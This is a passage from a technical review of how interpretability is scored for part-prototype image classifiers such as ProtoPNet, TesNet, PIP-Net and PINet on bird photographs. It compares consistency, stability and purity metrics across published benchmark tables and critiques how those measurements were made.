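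The three versions give the same networks different stability scores. A ProtoPNet prototype keeps its parts in more than half of the photographs in the original version, but in about a quarter in the adversarial version. TesNet's lead over ProtoPNet also grows, from 11.6 points in the original version to 21.6 in the overlap version and 26.9 in the adversarial one.

Subtracting the overlap score from the original score also gives a minimum for how often the original version counts a prototype as stable even though its box moved too far to pass the overlap test. ProtoPNet's box moved that far in 64.9% of cases. Its original score is 18.7 points higher than its overlap score, so the part vector must have stayed the same despite such a move in at least 18.7% of cases, or 29% of the moves (assuming that both versions used the same noise). For Huang and colleagues' own network, the minimum is 6%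 of the moves. Much of ProtoPNet's original score therefore comes from boxes that moved, but the published numbers don't show how many of these moves were harmless shifts across a large belly and how many were jumps between empty regions.

The adversarial scores aren't a worst case either. Huang and colleagues say they ran the attack "for 4 runs" with standard settings, but they don't give the limit on the pixel changes. Hoffmann and colleagues used 40 rounds. A longer attack, or one aimed at a specific destination, might lower all the scores further. These comparisons also cover only one backbone, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold on the other four in the main benchmark.

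### PINet: training for stability

In *PINet* (AAAI 2026), Shin, Bae and colleagues use the original stability score, with random noise at a standard deviation of 0.2, and design a network to raise it. They argue that nobody can train a network on every possible perturbation. Their alternative is inspired by phantasia, the human ability to picture an object roughly without seeing it.

During training, PINet processes each photograph together with a blank image of the same size. After the backbone's first layer, it keeps the blank image's values only where the photograph produced positive values. It then shifts these values upwards so that negative ones don't fade out in later layers. In effect, the rest of the backbone receives an outline of where the first layer responded, without the photograph's detail. Shin and colleagues found that the resulting feature map partly resembles the one from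 a noisy photograph.

A second set of prototypes learns from these rough feature maps. Additional loss terms bring the normal and rough versions closer together. One compares how the most strongly activated position relates to all other positions in the normal and rough feature maps, and another rewards similarity between the normal and rough prototypes. A third trains the network to classify the bird from the rough features. PINet also uses a component from Huang and colleagues' network that lets prototypes contribute only to the score of their own class.

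PINet has the highest stability score in the comparison on each of six convolutional backbones, with scores from 73.6 to 77.9. It scores 76.1 with ResNet34, compared with 72.1 for Huang and colleagues' network, and 77.9 with VGG19, compared with 63.5. Shin and colleagues probably copied the scores for ProtoPNet, TesNet, ProtoPool and Huang and colleagues' network, because they match the earlier published ones on the backbones that both papers cover. PINet's lead would be partly an artefact if its noise was milder than the noise behind the copied scores, and neither paper gives the pixel scale. Shin and colleagues' noise reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy with ResNet34 from 79.2% to 69.4%. That seems a small loss for noise of 51 brightness levels, so I suspect they added it to normalised images.

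I think another test in the same paper, which computes the consistency score on noisy photographs, is more informative. Empty boxes don't raise the score, and a head prototype can still pass if an eye falls just outside the box.

| Network (ResNet34) | Consistency, clean images | Consistency, noisy images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 30.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 36.2 |
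| PINet | 70.9 | 52.1 |

Huang and colleagues' network and PINet are practically equal on clean images. When noise is added, Huang and colleagues' network loses about half of its consistent prototypes, even though it has the best stability score in its own paper, while PINet loses about a quarter. The 0.8 threshold may exaggerate these losses, but PINet's advantage under noise is much larger than the 4-point difference between the two networks' stability scores.

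It is less clear whether the blank image produces this advantage. When Shin and colleagues removed the step that restricts the blank image to the photograph's active regions, the ResNet34 network's stability fell to 67.0, but its accuracy also fell from 85.1% to 53.6%. The method therefore needs this step to work at all, and the result is little evidence about stability in particular. The paper's main comparisons lack a better control, which would be an ordinary part-prototype network trained on photographs with added Gaussian noise. This score uses only one kind of perturbation, so the control doesn't require training on every kind, which may be impossible. *The Co-12 Recipe* recommends training on the variations that are likely to occur in use, and Hoffmann and colleagues had already found that training with random JPEG compression helped.

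PINet's advantage may also depend on the type of backbone. Its stability is 61.4 with ViT-T and 66.9 with ViT-S, both vision transformers, and Shin and colleagues attribute these scores to the different structure of transformers. Huang and colleagues' network had already scored 65.7 with DeiT-Ti and 67.9 with DeiT-S, which are transformers of similar size but with different pretraining.

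## How does prototype purity differ from the consistency score?

Purity is the share of a prototype's ten best matches that contain the same labelled bird part. Nauta and colleagues introduced it with PIP-Net in 2023. Purity and the consistency score both test whether a prototype keeps to the same bird part, but they can rank two networks in opposite orders.

### Ten patches

To compute a prototype's purity, Nauta and colleagues find the ten photographs that match it most strongly, from any species. From each they take a patch of 32 by 32 pixels at the place of the match and check which labelled points lie inside. Let *T<sub>j</sub>* be the ten photographs for prototype *j*, and let *r<sub>j,i</sub>(x)* be 1 if the point for part *i* is inside the patch from photograph *x* and 0 otherwise. Then

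$$\text{purity}_j = \max_i \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x \in T_j} r_{j,i}(x)$$

Suppose the crown's point is inside seven of the ten patches. The forehead's point is inside four, three of which also contain the crown. Of the two remaining patches, one contains the left wing and the other shows only leaves. The shares are 0.7 for the crown, 0.4 for the forehead and 0.1 for the wing, so the purity is 0.7.

A network's purity is the average purity of all prototypes with at least one non-zero weight in the final sum. Nauta and colleagues use a fixed number of best matches because similarity scales differ between networks, so a similarity threshold for patches would have to be set separately for each network.

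Labelling left and right parts separately can also lower purity. If five of the ten birds face left and five face right, a prototype that always lands on the visible eye gets only 0.5. Nauta and colleagues don't make clear in their main text whether they merged such pairs.

### Purity and consistency side by side

| | Purity | Consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | The ten best matches | All test photographs of the class, about 29 |
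| Species | Any | The prototype's own |
| Box | 32 × 32 pixels, 2% of the image | 72 × 72 pixels, 10% of the image |
| Furthest a point can be from the centre, in each direction | 16 pixels | 36 pixels |
| Photographs in which the part is hidden | Count as misses | Left out (in the supplement's version) |
| Score for the network | Average of the prototypes' largest shares | Percentage of prototypes with a largest share of at least 0.8 |

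Purity is an average, so no pass threshold distorts it. It resembles in this way the soft score that Carmichael and colleagues prefer, although their score uses the larger box.

A prototype can score high on purity and still be inconsistent, because the two scores use different sets of photographs. For example, a species may have 29 test photographs, all showing the crown, that include a prototype's ten best matches. If the prototype lands on the crown in those ten but in only 8 of the other 19, its purity is 1.00, but its largest share for the consistency score is 18/29 = 0.62, so it fails. A user who looks up the best matches will see ten crowns, and may then assume the prototype has matched a crown in an explanation where it has matched a wing. One argument for purity is that weak matches add less to the class score than strong ones, so mistakes in them affect the prediction less.

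A prototype that always peaks 25 pixels below the eye passes the consistency test because the eye is in every measuring box, but its purity is 0 unless some other labelled point is closer.

In a second experiment, Nauta and colleagues measured purity on PartImageNet, a collection of photographs from 158 ImageNet classes with the objects' parts outlined. Instead of only the best matches, they counted every image in which a prototype scored above 0.5 (PIP-Net's scores run from 0 to 1), and average purity was 92%. This suggests that PIP-Net's prototypes keep to the same part beyond their ten best matches, but a patch only had to overlap a part's outline, which is easier than containing a particular point. Nauta and colleagues didn't test any other network this way.

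### The 2023 results

On CUB, Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net with four earlier networks. The spreads are standard deviations across a network's prototypes.

| Network | Backbone | Purity, training images | Purity, test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.35 ± 0.20 | 0.36 ± 0.21 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 ± 0.21 | 0.43 ± 0.22 |
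| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.46 ± 0.22 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet50 | 0.63 ± 0.25 | 0.65 ± 0.25 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.92 ± 0.16 | 0.93 ± 0.15 |

The training and test values are nearly identical, so the prototypes keep to their parts about as well on new photographs as on those they learned from.

ProtoTree's purity of 0.13 is close to chance. A randomly placed patch contains a given part's point about 2% of the time, but purity is the highest rate among fifteen parts, so a single hit in ten patches is enough for 0.1. If the parts varied independently, random patches would average slightly above 0.1.

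Nauta and colleagues note that among the four earlier networks, purity rises with the number of prototypes. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, ProtoPShare 400, and ProtoPool and ProtoTree 202 each. This fits their "sun or dog" example, in which a network with few prototypes has to use one prototype for several things. But ProtoPool and ProtoTree have the same number of prototypes and differ in purity by 0.22, so the number can't be the whole explanation. PIP-Net also has high purity with only 495 prototypes on ConvNeXt and 731 on ResNet50.

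### Backbone, grid and training

PIP-Net's purity rises from 0.63 to 0.92 when its backbone is changed from ResNet50 to ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network. A finer grid can't explain the gain, because ConvNeXt's grid is slightly coarser (26 by 26 against 28 by 28). The gap already exists after the first round of training, which uses only pairs of altered patches and no species labels. At that stage, purity is 0.29 with ResNet50 and 0.61 with ConvNeXt, which is already higher than the purity of any of the four earlier networks after full training.

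Nauta and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference between ConvNeXt-tiny and ResNet50, but tested none of them. ConvNeXt's first layer cuts the image into separate patches, which may help it learn parts. ResNet50 has 2,048 channels to turn into prototypes, while ConvNeXt-tiny has 768. The last layers of ResNets may also preserve location information poorly.

The grid could matter more in the comparison with older networks, most of which use 7 by 7 positions. On that grid, the 32-pixel patches lie side by side without overlapping, so each labelled point is in exactly one of them. Suppose a prototype always follows a spot 8 pixels to the right of a labelled point and 8 pixels below it. The spot and the point fall in the same patch about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so the prototype's purity is about 0.56. On a 28 by 28 grid, the centre of the patch can be within 4 pixels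 of the spot in each direction. The labelled point is then at most 12 pixels from the centre in each direction and always inside the patch, so the same prototype has a purity of 1.00.

This only helps a prototype that already follows one spot. *What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024) tested HPnet on both grids. HPnet is an earlier relative of ProtoPNet that arranges its prototypes along a tree of classes. Its purity was 0.14 on both grids, using a stricter version of the measure described below, and its accuracy fell from 36.2% to 20.7% on the finer grid.

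In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) ran PIP-Net on a coarse grid of 7 by 7 positions and got a purity of 0.35 on training images, compared with the original 0.92. They also restricted how much of the backbone could adapt. The caption of their results table describes the backbone as frozen, while the text says that they unfroze its final stage. Their results don't separate the effect of the coarse grid from that of the restricted training.

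Manogaran and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for the effect of PIP-Net's patch-pair training, which they also use in their network, HComP-Net. This network has a ConvNeXt-tiny backbone and a 26 by 26 grid. When they removed the patch-pair training and kept everything else, purity fell from 0.72 to 0.53, but accuracy rose from 70.0% to 81.6%.

The most useful comparison would be with a ProtoPNet that has a ConvNeXt backbone and a 26 by 26 grid. Without it, we can't attribute the difference between ProtoPNet's 0.44 and PIP-Net's 0.92 to the design of PIP-Net's prototypes alone.

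Janusz and colleagues' own network, ProtoQuant, gives some idea of how much purity a backbone can supply without prototype training. They freeze a trained classifier's backbone and learn a codebook, a list of vectors (ten per class, as a rule of thumb) that together approximate the backbone's feature vectors. This stage groups similar features without using species labels. The codebook vectors then serve as prototypes, and a final layer learns how much each one counts towards each species.

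ProtoQuant's purity is 0.47 on both training and test images, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.44 and 0.46. Grouping the features of a fixed backbone therefore produced prototypes as pure as those from ProtoPNet's special training. However, the backbone had presumably already been through ordinary species training, because its original final layer still classified about 87% of CUB photographs correctly when given codebook vectors instead of the real features. Janusz and colleagues don't name the backbone used for the purity result, and a ConvNeXt would have an advantage over ProtoPNet's ResNet.

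### ProtoPool and ProtoPNet change places

ProtoPool has lower purity than ProtoPNet, at 0.35 against 0.44. But in Huang and colleagues' measurements, ProtoPool has the higher consistency score on all five backbones pretrained on ImageNet. Its lead ranges from 4.6 points with VGG19 to 23.6 points with DenseNet121.

The 0.8 threshold is not enough to explain the difference between ProtoPool's consistency and purity scores. Many excellent prototypes and many terrible ones could together give a high pass rate and a low average, but ProtoPool's published purity scores aren't spread widely enough for that. On test images they have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so at most 19% of its prototypes can have a purity of 0.8 or more (by Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean). Its consistency scores are between 32.4 and 48.5, so even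 with the same threshold, far fewer of its prototypes would pass on purity than on consistency.

The size of the box probably matters, and ProtoTree provides the best evidence. Huang and colleagues test each ProtoTree prototype on its 30 best matches from any species, much as purity uses the ten best. By the same inequality, at most 6% of ProtoTree's prototypes can have a purity of 0.8 or more, but between 10.0% and 21.5% pass the consistency test. The main remaining difference is that the consistency box has five times the area of the purity box, although the treatment of hidden parts may also contribute. If ProtoPool's matches tend to fall between 16 and 36 pixels from the labelled points, the larger box would raise its consistency score without affecting its purity, but nobody appears to have measured these distances.

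Another untested possibility is that ProtoPool's prototypes keep to one part in the species that Huang and colleagues test but not in others. This would lower their purity, because the ten best matches can come from several species. ProtoPNet's prototypes have less opportunity to vary in this way, because training pushes them away from other species, so their best matches should mostly come from their own.

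Schlinge and colleagues found that ProtoPool's matches overlapped the background more than those of ProtoPNet or PIP-Net. This might help explain ProtoPool's low purity, but it doesn't explain why the two measures disagree, since a prototype that matches leaves should score badly on both. Some of the disagreement may also come from the two teams training their networks separately. Scoring one set of trained networks with both measures, and changing the box, the photographs and the threshold one at a time, would show which explanation is right.

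Schlinge and colleagues also report a disagreement for PIP-Net, whose part consistency they say "drops notably" compared with its published purity. They note that purity covers only the ten nearest images. Weaker matches may well be less reliable, but this result is poor evidence for it because they used a 7 by 7 grid and their version of consistency, which averages over all the parts, isn't comparable with purity.

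### Prototypes that related species share

When several species share a prototype, its ten best matches may all come from just one of them, so ordinary purity may not cover the others. Manogaran and colleagues needed to fix this for HComP-Net, which places prototypes at the branching points of an evolutionary tree of 190 CUB species. Each prototype is supposed to capture a trait that all the species below its branching point share.

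The purity calculation takes the ten best matches from each of these related species separately and finds the share that show each part. It keeps each part's lowest share among the species, and the purity is the highest of these minimums. Suppose three species have shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for the eye, and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 for the crown. The eye gets 0.3 and the crown 0.6, so the purity is 0.6. A prototype therefore can't get a high purity by matching the eye in two species and something else in the third.

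Taking the minimum also penalises prototypes with many species below them in the tree. If a prototype lands on the crown 80% of the time in each of ten species, and the photographs vary independently, the lowest of the ten shares will average about 0.59, compared with 0.80 for a single species. Scores from different levels of the tree are therefore hard to compare.

HComP-Net's purity is 0.77, against 0.14 for HPnet. The 0.77 excludes the 16.5% of prototypes that the network marks as too specific to some of the species, and including them lowers it to 0.72. The marked prototypes have a purity of 0.29, so the network mostly marks impure prototypes, even though it has no part labels. Manogaran and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from the photographs, which eliminates one common source of impure prototypes.

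### Splitting mixed prototypes

Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, use purity to check YoursProtoP, a method that repairs mixed prototypes by splitting them. It starts from a trained PIP-Net and finds prototypes whose best patches form two or more groups, with feature vectors that are similar within each group and dissimilar between groups. It copies such a prototype along with its class weights, then trains the original on one group of patches and the copy on the other while the rest of the network stays fixed.

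On CUB, splitting the ten prototypes with the most dissimilar groups raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90, while the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The results table lists the 0.90 beside purity values for ProtoPNet and other networks, but those values are averages over all the prototypes in a network. The original PIP-Net averages 0.92 over all its prototypes on training images, so the 0.90 isn't a new record.

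Michalski and colleagues also showed the ten prototypes to 18 people, who judged 91.7% of them inconsistent even though their average purity was high, at 0.84. The method can flag a prototype when as few as two patches form a second group, so it can flag one with eight crown patches and two wing patches, which has a purity of 0.8. The two groups may also show the same part in different colours, which people notice but which doesn't lower purity.

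The participants rated 88.3% of the prototypes as more consistent after the split. They had sorted the patches into groups themselves a few minutes earlier, which may have inclined them to approve of the result.

For FunnyBirds, the computer-generated dataset, Michalski and colleagues define a stricter variant called pattern purity. It equals 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of different combinations of parts among the ten best patches. If nine patches show only a leg and the tenth shows a leg and a wing, ordinary purity is 1.0 because every patch contains the leg, but pattern purity is 0.5. The first few splits raised pattern purity the most, and accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. On CUB, accuracy didn't change after the ten splits, but these affected only a small fraction of PIP-Net's several hundred prototypes, so accuracy might still fall if many more were split.

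## What do the scores show about popular prototype models?

Most prototypes in the popular part-prototype networks fail the consistency test. In 2023, Huang and colleagues scored five existing models on five backbones each. More than half of the prototypes passed in only four of these 25 networks. In ProtoPNet, which later models build on, between 15.1% and 31.6% of prototypes passed, depending on the backbone.

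### The 2023 benchmark

Huang and colleagues reimplemented the five models from their released code, using convolutional backbones pretrained on ImageNet. They cropped every CUB photograph to the bird and added 30 rotated, skewed, sheared or mirrored copies of each training image.

Each cell below gives consistency, stability and accuracy as percentages, in that order. The last column gives only the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the same backbone and no prototypes.

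| Backbone | ProtoTree | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | Deformable ProtoPNet | TesNet | No prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet34 | 10.0 / 21.6 / 70.1 | 15.1 / 53.8 / 79.2 | 32.4 / 57.6 / 80.3 | 39.9 / 57.0 / 81.1 | 53.3 / 65.4 / 82.8 | 82.3 |
| ResNet152 | 16.4 / 23.2 / 71.2 | 28.3 / 56.7 / 78.0 | 35.7 / 58.4 / 81.5 | 44.2 / 53.5 / 82.0 | 48.6 / 60.0 / 82.7 | 81.5 |
| VGG19 | 17.6 / 19.8 / 68.7 | 31.6 / 60.4 / 78.0 | 36.2 / 62.7 / 78.4 | 40.6 / 61.5 / 77.9 | 46.8 / 58.2 / 81.4 | 75.1 |
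| DenseNet121 | 21.5 / 24.4 / 73.2 | 24.9 / 58.9 / 80.2 | 48.5 / 55.3 / 81.5 | 61.4 / 64.7 / 82.6 | 63.1 / 66.1 / 84.8 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet161 | 18.8 / 28.9 / 72.4 | 21.2 / 58.2 / 80.1 | 40.6 / 61.2 / 82.0 | 46.7 / 63.9 / 83.3 | 62.2 / 67.5 / 84.6 | 82.2 |

The models rank in the same order for consistency on every backbone, from TesNet at the top to ProtoTree at the bottom. With ResNet34, about 300 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are consistent, or one or two of the ten for each species on average.

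The backbone matters almost as much as the model. ProtoPNet's consistency more than doubles from ResNet34 to VGG19, but VGG19 is TesNet's worst backbone. A ProtoPNet score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the backbone. The 2026 comparison in *OPAL* lists ProtoPNet at 28.3 for consistency and 56.7 for stability, which are the 2023 scores for ResNet152. The 2023 scores for ResNet34 were 15.1 and 53.8.

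Stability separates the models less clearly. ProtoTree scores far lower than the rest, but the other 20 networks score between 53.5 and 67.5. On VGG19, TesNet has the highest consistency and accuracy, but its stability is lower than that of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a few pictures are unreliable evidence about a network's prototypes. They note that other researchers had already applied ProtoPNet's design to image segmentation, person re-identification and reinforcement learning with only such pictures as evidence. They also call most of ProtoPNet's prototypes "not interpretable", which is too strong, because even a prototype that lands on the same part in 75% of photographs fails the test.

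### The same models on vision transformers

Huang and colleagues' supplement reports tests of ProtoPNet and TesNet on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and produces one vector for each. The 196 vectors form a 14 by 14 grid, which is used as the feature map. Each table cell again gives consistency, stability and accuracy.

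| Backbone | ProtoPNet | TesNet | No prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Ti | 27.3 / 59.0 / 77.2 | 38.4 / 61.4 / 81.2 | 81.2 |
| DeiT-S | 12.3 / 57.5 / 78.1 | 29.0 / 63.1 / 80.4 | 82.2 |
| DeiT-B | 16.9 / 56.6 / 76.0 | 36.2 / 62.4 / 82.9 | 82.5 |

Huang and colleagues describe these results as similar to those on convolutional backbones, which is true of ProtoPNet but not of TesNet's consistency. TesNet's best consistency here (38.4) is lower than its worst on a convolutional backbone (46.8), even though its accuracy is only slightly lower. A possible reason is that transformer layers let every patch draw on information from the whole image, so the vector at one position need not describe the part of the bird there. A coarse grid can't be the reason, because this grid is finer than the usual 7 by 7.

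### Which differences are reliable?

ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet are the easiest to compare, because their prototypes belong to single classes and Huang and colleagues tested each one on all the test photographs of its class. TesNet leads ProtoPNet by 15 to 41 points on the convolutional backbones, and Deformable ProtoPNet always scores between them. However, a deformable prototype has several pieces that can move apart. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a special rule for these pieces, so one box presumably represents them all.

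Of the two models with shared prototypes, ProtoTree was scored on each prototype's 30 strongest matches and ProtoPool on one species per prototype, as described earlier. ProtoTree comes last even though its choice of photographs should raise its score. The size of its deficit is less certain because it has only about 200 prototypes. If they are treated as a random sample, a score near 20% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Chance could easily explain ProtoTree's deficits of 2.4 and 3.4 points against ProtoPNet on the two DenseNets, but not those of 11.9 points on ResNet152 and 14.0 on VGG19.

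ProtoPool's place above ProtoPNet is more doubtful. It has 202 prototypes, and its lead of 4.6 points on VGG19 is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 3.5. Its leads of 17 to 24 points on ResNet34 and the DenseNets are too large to be explained by sampling error, but they may come partly from testing each prototype on its most favourable species. ProtoPNet ranks above ProtoPool on purity. Scoring ProtoPNet's prototypes on their 30 strongest images as well would show how much the choice of images matters, without training a new network.

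Training the same model twice can also give different scores. Huang and colleagues say that "our results" are averages over four training runs, but "our results" probably refers only to the network they propose. If so, the scores of the five older models come from one run each, with no measure of how much they vary.

### Do consistency and accuracy rise together?

Huang and colleagues report that both scores correlate strongly and positively with accuracy. If this held generally, designers wouldn't have to choose between an accurate network and an interpretable one, and a more accurate prototype network would usually have better prototypes. The paper supports the reported correlation in three ways.

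In the benchmark table, the models rank in exactly the same order by accuracy as by consistency on four of the five backbones. On the fifth, VGG19, Deformable ProtoPNet is second in consistency but second to last in accuracy. This is a strong pattern, but the 25 networks are the same five models trained on each backbone, so they provide much less independent evidence than 25 unrelated networks would. The link between accuracy and stability is weaker, as TesNet's result on VGG19 shows.

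The pattern also changes when the model stays the same and the backbone varies. TesNet has its highest consistency and accuracy on the two DenseNets and its lowest on VGG19. ProtoPNet, by contrast, has its two highest consistency scores on VGG19 and ResNet152, where its accuracy is lowest (78.0% on both). Among the transformers, ProtoPNet has its highest accuracy and lowest consistency on DeiT-S.

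The second piece of evidence compares species within ProtoPNet. Huang and colleagues grouped the 200 species by how many of their prototypes are consistent and plotted each group's average accuracy. On all three backbones they tried, accuracy was higher for species with more consistent prototypes. However, the photographs could explain this even if the prototypes have no effect on accuracy. If most pictures of a species show a clear side view, the network will recognise the species more easily and its boxes will land on the same part more often. Both scores for a species come from the same 29 or so test images, so a few pictures of half-hidden birds can lower both. Measuring accuracy on half of a species' photographs and consistency on the other half would stop individual odd pictures from affecting both scores, but it would not correct for some species being easier to photograph in general.

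The group averages also don't show how much species within a group differ. With ResNet34, an average of 1.5 out of ten prototypes are consistent, so few species can have mostly consistent prototypes. The highest group averages may therefore come from a few species.

The third piece of evidence is the rise in ProtoPNet's consistency during training. Accuracy also rises during training, but two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated whether or not one affects the other.

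### Accurate networks with inconsistent prototypes

Some results in the same paper go against a general link. Huang and colleagues also tested ProtoTree with a ResNet50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, and combined several of these trees by adding their class scores.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoTree, ResNet152, ImageNet | 16.4 | 23.2 | 71.2 |
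| ProtoTree, ResNet50, iNaturalist | 16.4 | 18.4 | 82.2 |
| Three iNaturalist ProtoTrees combined | 17.2 | 19.8 | 86.6 |
| Five iNaturalist ProtoTrees combined | 16.8 | 18.5 | 87.2 |
| TesNet, DenseNet121, ImageNet | 63.1 | 66.1 | 84.8 |

Five combined ProtoTrees are more accurate than any single network in the main benchmark table, even though five out of six of their prototypes are inconsistent. Adding up the scores of several networks lets their separate mistakes cancel out without changing the prototypes. The combined trees therefore show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent prototypes, but not that consistent prototypes are useless to a single network.

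The single iNaturalist tree is better evidence against the link. It is 11 points more accurate than the ImageNet tree on ResNet152, with identical consistency. ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet are about 4 points more accurate with the iNaturalist backbone than on ResNet152, at 85.5% and 85.6%, but slightly less consistent, at 34.6 and 39.7. Stability is lower for all three models with the iNaturalist backbone. The two backbones also differ in depth, so this doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but the iNaturalist backbone evidently improves accuracy without making the prototypes keep to their parts.

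Later results with stronger backbones are more extreme. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, retrained four of the older models on DINO and DINOv2, vision transformers that learned from photographs without labels. These are their results for the larger DINOv2 backbone with five prototypes per species:

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
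| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 1.3 | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8 | 80.4 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 29.3 | 57.5 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 58.6 | 74.6 | 90.4 |

The models still rank in nearly the same order by accuracy as by consistency, so the ranking alone would support the 2023 claim. But only 13 of ProtoPNet's 1,000 prototypes count as consistent, and its accuracy is only about 2 points below TesNet's. ProtoPNet's accuracy is also 8 points higher than its best in 2023, when far more of its prototypes were consistent.

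The pictures in Zhu and colleagues' paper suggest how this happens. ProtoPNet's strongest activations are mostly scattered over the background. The boxes of a species' five prototypes also overlap by 88% on average within each photograph. If background positions carry information about the whole bird, as they can in a transformer, the network can recognise the species from them. A user would then see a patch of background as the explanation for a correct prediction.

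Deformable ProtoPNet has the highest stability score of the four models, 80.4, although almost none of its prototypes keep to the same bird part. Empty boxes count as stable and may explain much of that score, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many there were.

TesNet stays first among the four models on all three backbones in the study, but Deformable ProtoPNet falls from second place to below ProtoPool. Zhu and colleagues used each model's official code, which its designers had developed for convolutional backbones, so better settings might improve the prototypes. With three prototypes per species instead of five, TesNet's consistency on the larger DINOv2 falls from 58.6 to 36.3, while its accuracy rises slightly to 90.7%.

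### Does consistency cause accuracy?

Huang and colleagues explain the correlation by noting that prototype networks are supposed to compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. If a prototype is inconsistent, the network may compare the head in one picture with the stomach in another, which will make its predictions less accurate.

This is unconvincing because ProtoPNet's class score depends only on how strongly each prototype matches, regardless of which part it matches. A prototype that matches the wing in one image and the belly in another can still help identify the species, as long as it responds weakly to other species. With ResNet34, 85% of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail, yet its accuracy is only 3.1 points below that of the same backbone without prototypes. With VGG19, its accuracy is 2.9 points above the backbone's. If mismatched parts severely reduced accuracy,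 both networks should do much worse.

A third factor may improve both. A backbone that preserves more detail, or a loss that makes the prototypes of a class differ from one another, could help the network separate species and keep each prototype on its part. Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet train the prototypes within a class to be orthogonal, and they lead the 2023 benchmark in consistency.

The best evidence comes from changing one component of a network and measuring both consistency and accuracy. The two components that Huang and colleagues add to their network raise both on all five convolutional backbones, which fits their explanation. But when they increase the weight of one training loss from 0.3 to 0.7 in their supplement, consistency rises by 2.3 to 5.4 points on the three backbones tested, while accuracy falls by 0.1 to 0.6 points. They suggest that too much weight on this loss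 interferes with learning to classify.

Zhu and colleagues separate the two quantities more clearly in an experiment. They first build prototypes by grouping the features of a frozen DINOv2 backbone, then train a small added part of the network to classify species.

| Stage of training | Consistency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes from the frozen backbone | 63.7 | 78.0 |
| Training on species labels added | 55.6 | 90.8 |
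| Training on species labels, plus a loss tying each patch to its prototype | 66.4 | 91.0 |

Training on species labels alone raises accuracy by 13 points and lowers consistency by 8. The extra loss then raises consistency by 11 points and barely affects accuracy. So in this network, at least, designers have to work on consistency separately from accuracy.

### The 2025 re-evaluation

Schlinge and colleagues separately compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, which was not in the 2023 benchmark. They trained each model four times and scored it with QuanProto, their open-source library of 22 measures for prototype networks. They also tested a version of ProtoPNet pruned with its original procedure, which removes prototypes that respond to background.

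Part consistency was low for all the models, averaging 42.8% for ProtoPNet, 43.3% for its pruned version, 42.2% for ProtoPool and 48.4% for PIP-Net. Removing prototypes from ProtoPNet made almost no difference to how well the remaining ones kept to a part. Schlinge and colleagues also found that a prototype's highlighted pixels cover about a tenth of the bird on average. A region that size can look like a clear part in a single photograph, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares many photographs.

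ProtoPNet's 42.8% cannot be compared with the 15.1% to 31.6% from 2023, because the scores are defined differently. Schlinge and colleagues average over the parts, so a prototype scores higher when its box contains several parts. If the average includes all fifteen parts, a score of 43% means that a typical box contains about six of them. They interpret the low scores as a sign that each prototype covers several parts, which is questionable because covering several parts would raise the score.

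The results therefore give the 2023 ranking little support. ProtoPool no longer has a clear lead over ProtoPNet, as the two are less than a point apart and each varies by about 3 points between runs. But this doesn't refute the earlier result, because the training was different as well as the score. Schlinge and colleagues halved the length of the prototype vectors to make training more reliable, and their ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 points less accurate than the originals. Their comparison also left out TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, so it doesn't check the largest differences in the 2023 table.

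PIP-Net's small lead fits its high purity. It led despite the coarse 7 by 7 grid that Schlinge and colleagues used for all the models to treat them equally.

The common grid also helps to explain PIP-Net's stability. Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed each photograph's brightness, contrast and colours, added noise, blur and JPEG compression, and measured how far each prototype's peak moved. This test uses no part labels, so empty boxes can't affect it. The peak moved by an average of 1.2 grid cells for ProtoPNet and 2.6 for ProtoPool, but only 0.05 for PIP-Net. Because the models share a grid, a finer grid can't explain PIP-Net's result, and its training on pairs of altered patches is the likelier cause. ProtoPool's result differs from the 2023 benchmark, where its stability was slightly higher than ProtoPNet's on four of the five backbones.

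## How have newer models raised the scores, and does a higher score mean better prototypes?

About 70% of the prototypes in the most consistent newer models keep to one bird part, compared with 15% to 32% in ProtoPNet. A higher consistency score means that more prototypes keep to one part. But a species' prototypes may all keep to the same part, which the score doesn't measure.

### Prototypes that count only for their own class

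In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed a network of their own alongside the two scores. They built it in stages and measured the consistency score at each one:

| Network | ResNet34 | ResNet152 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet161 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 52.9 | 50.7 | 44.6 | 52.9 | 56.3 |
| With score aggregation | 67.5 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
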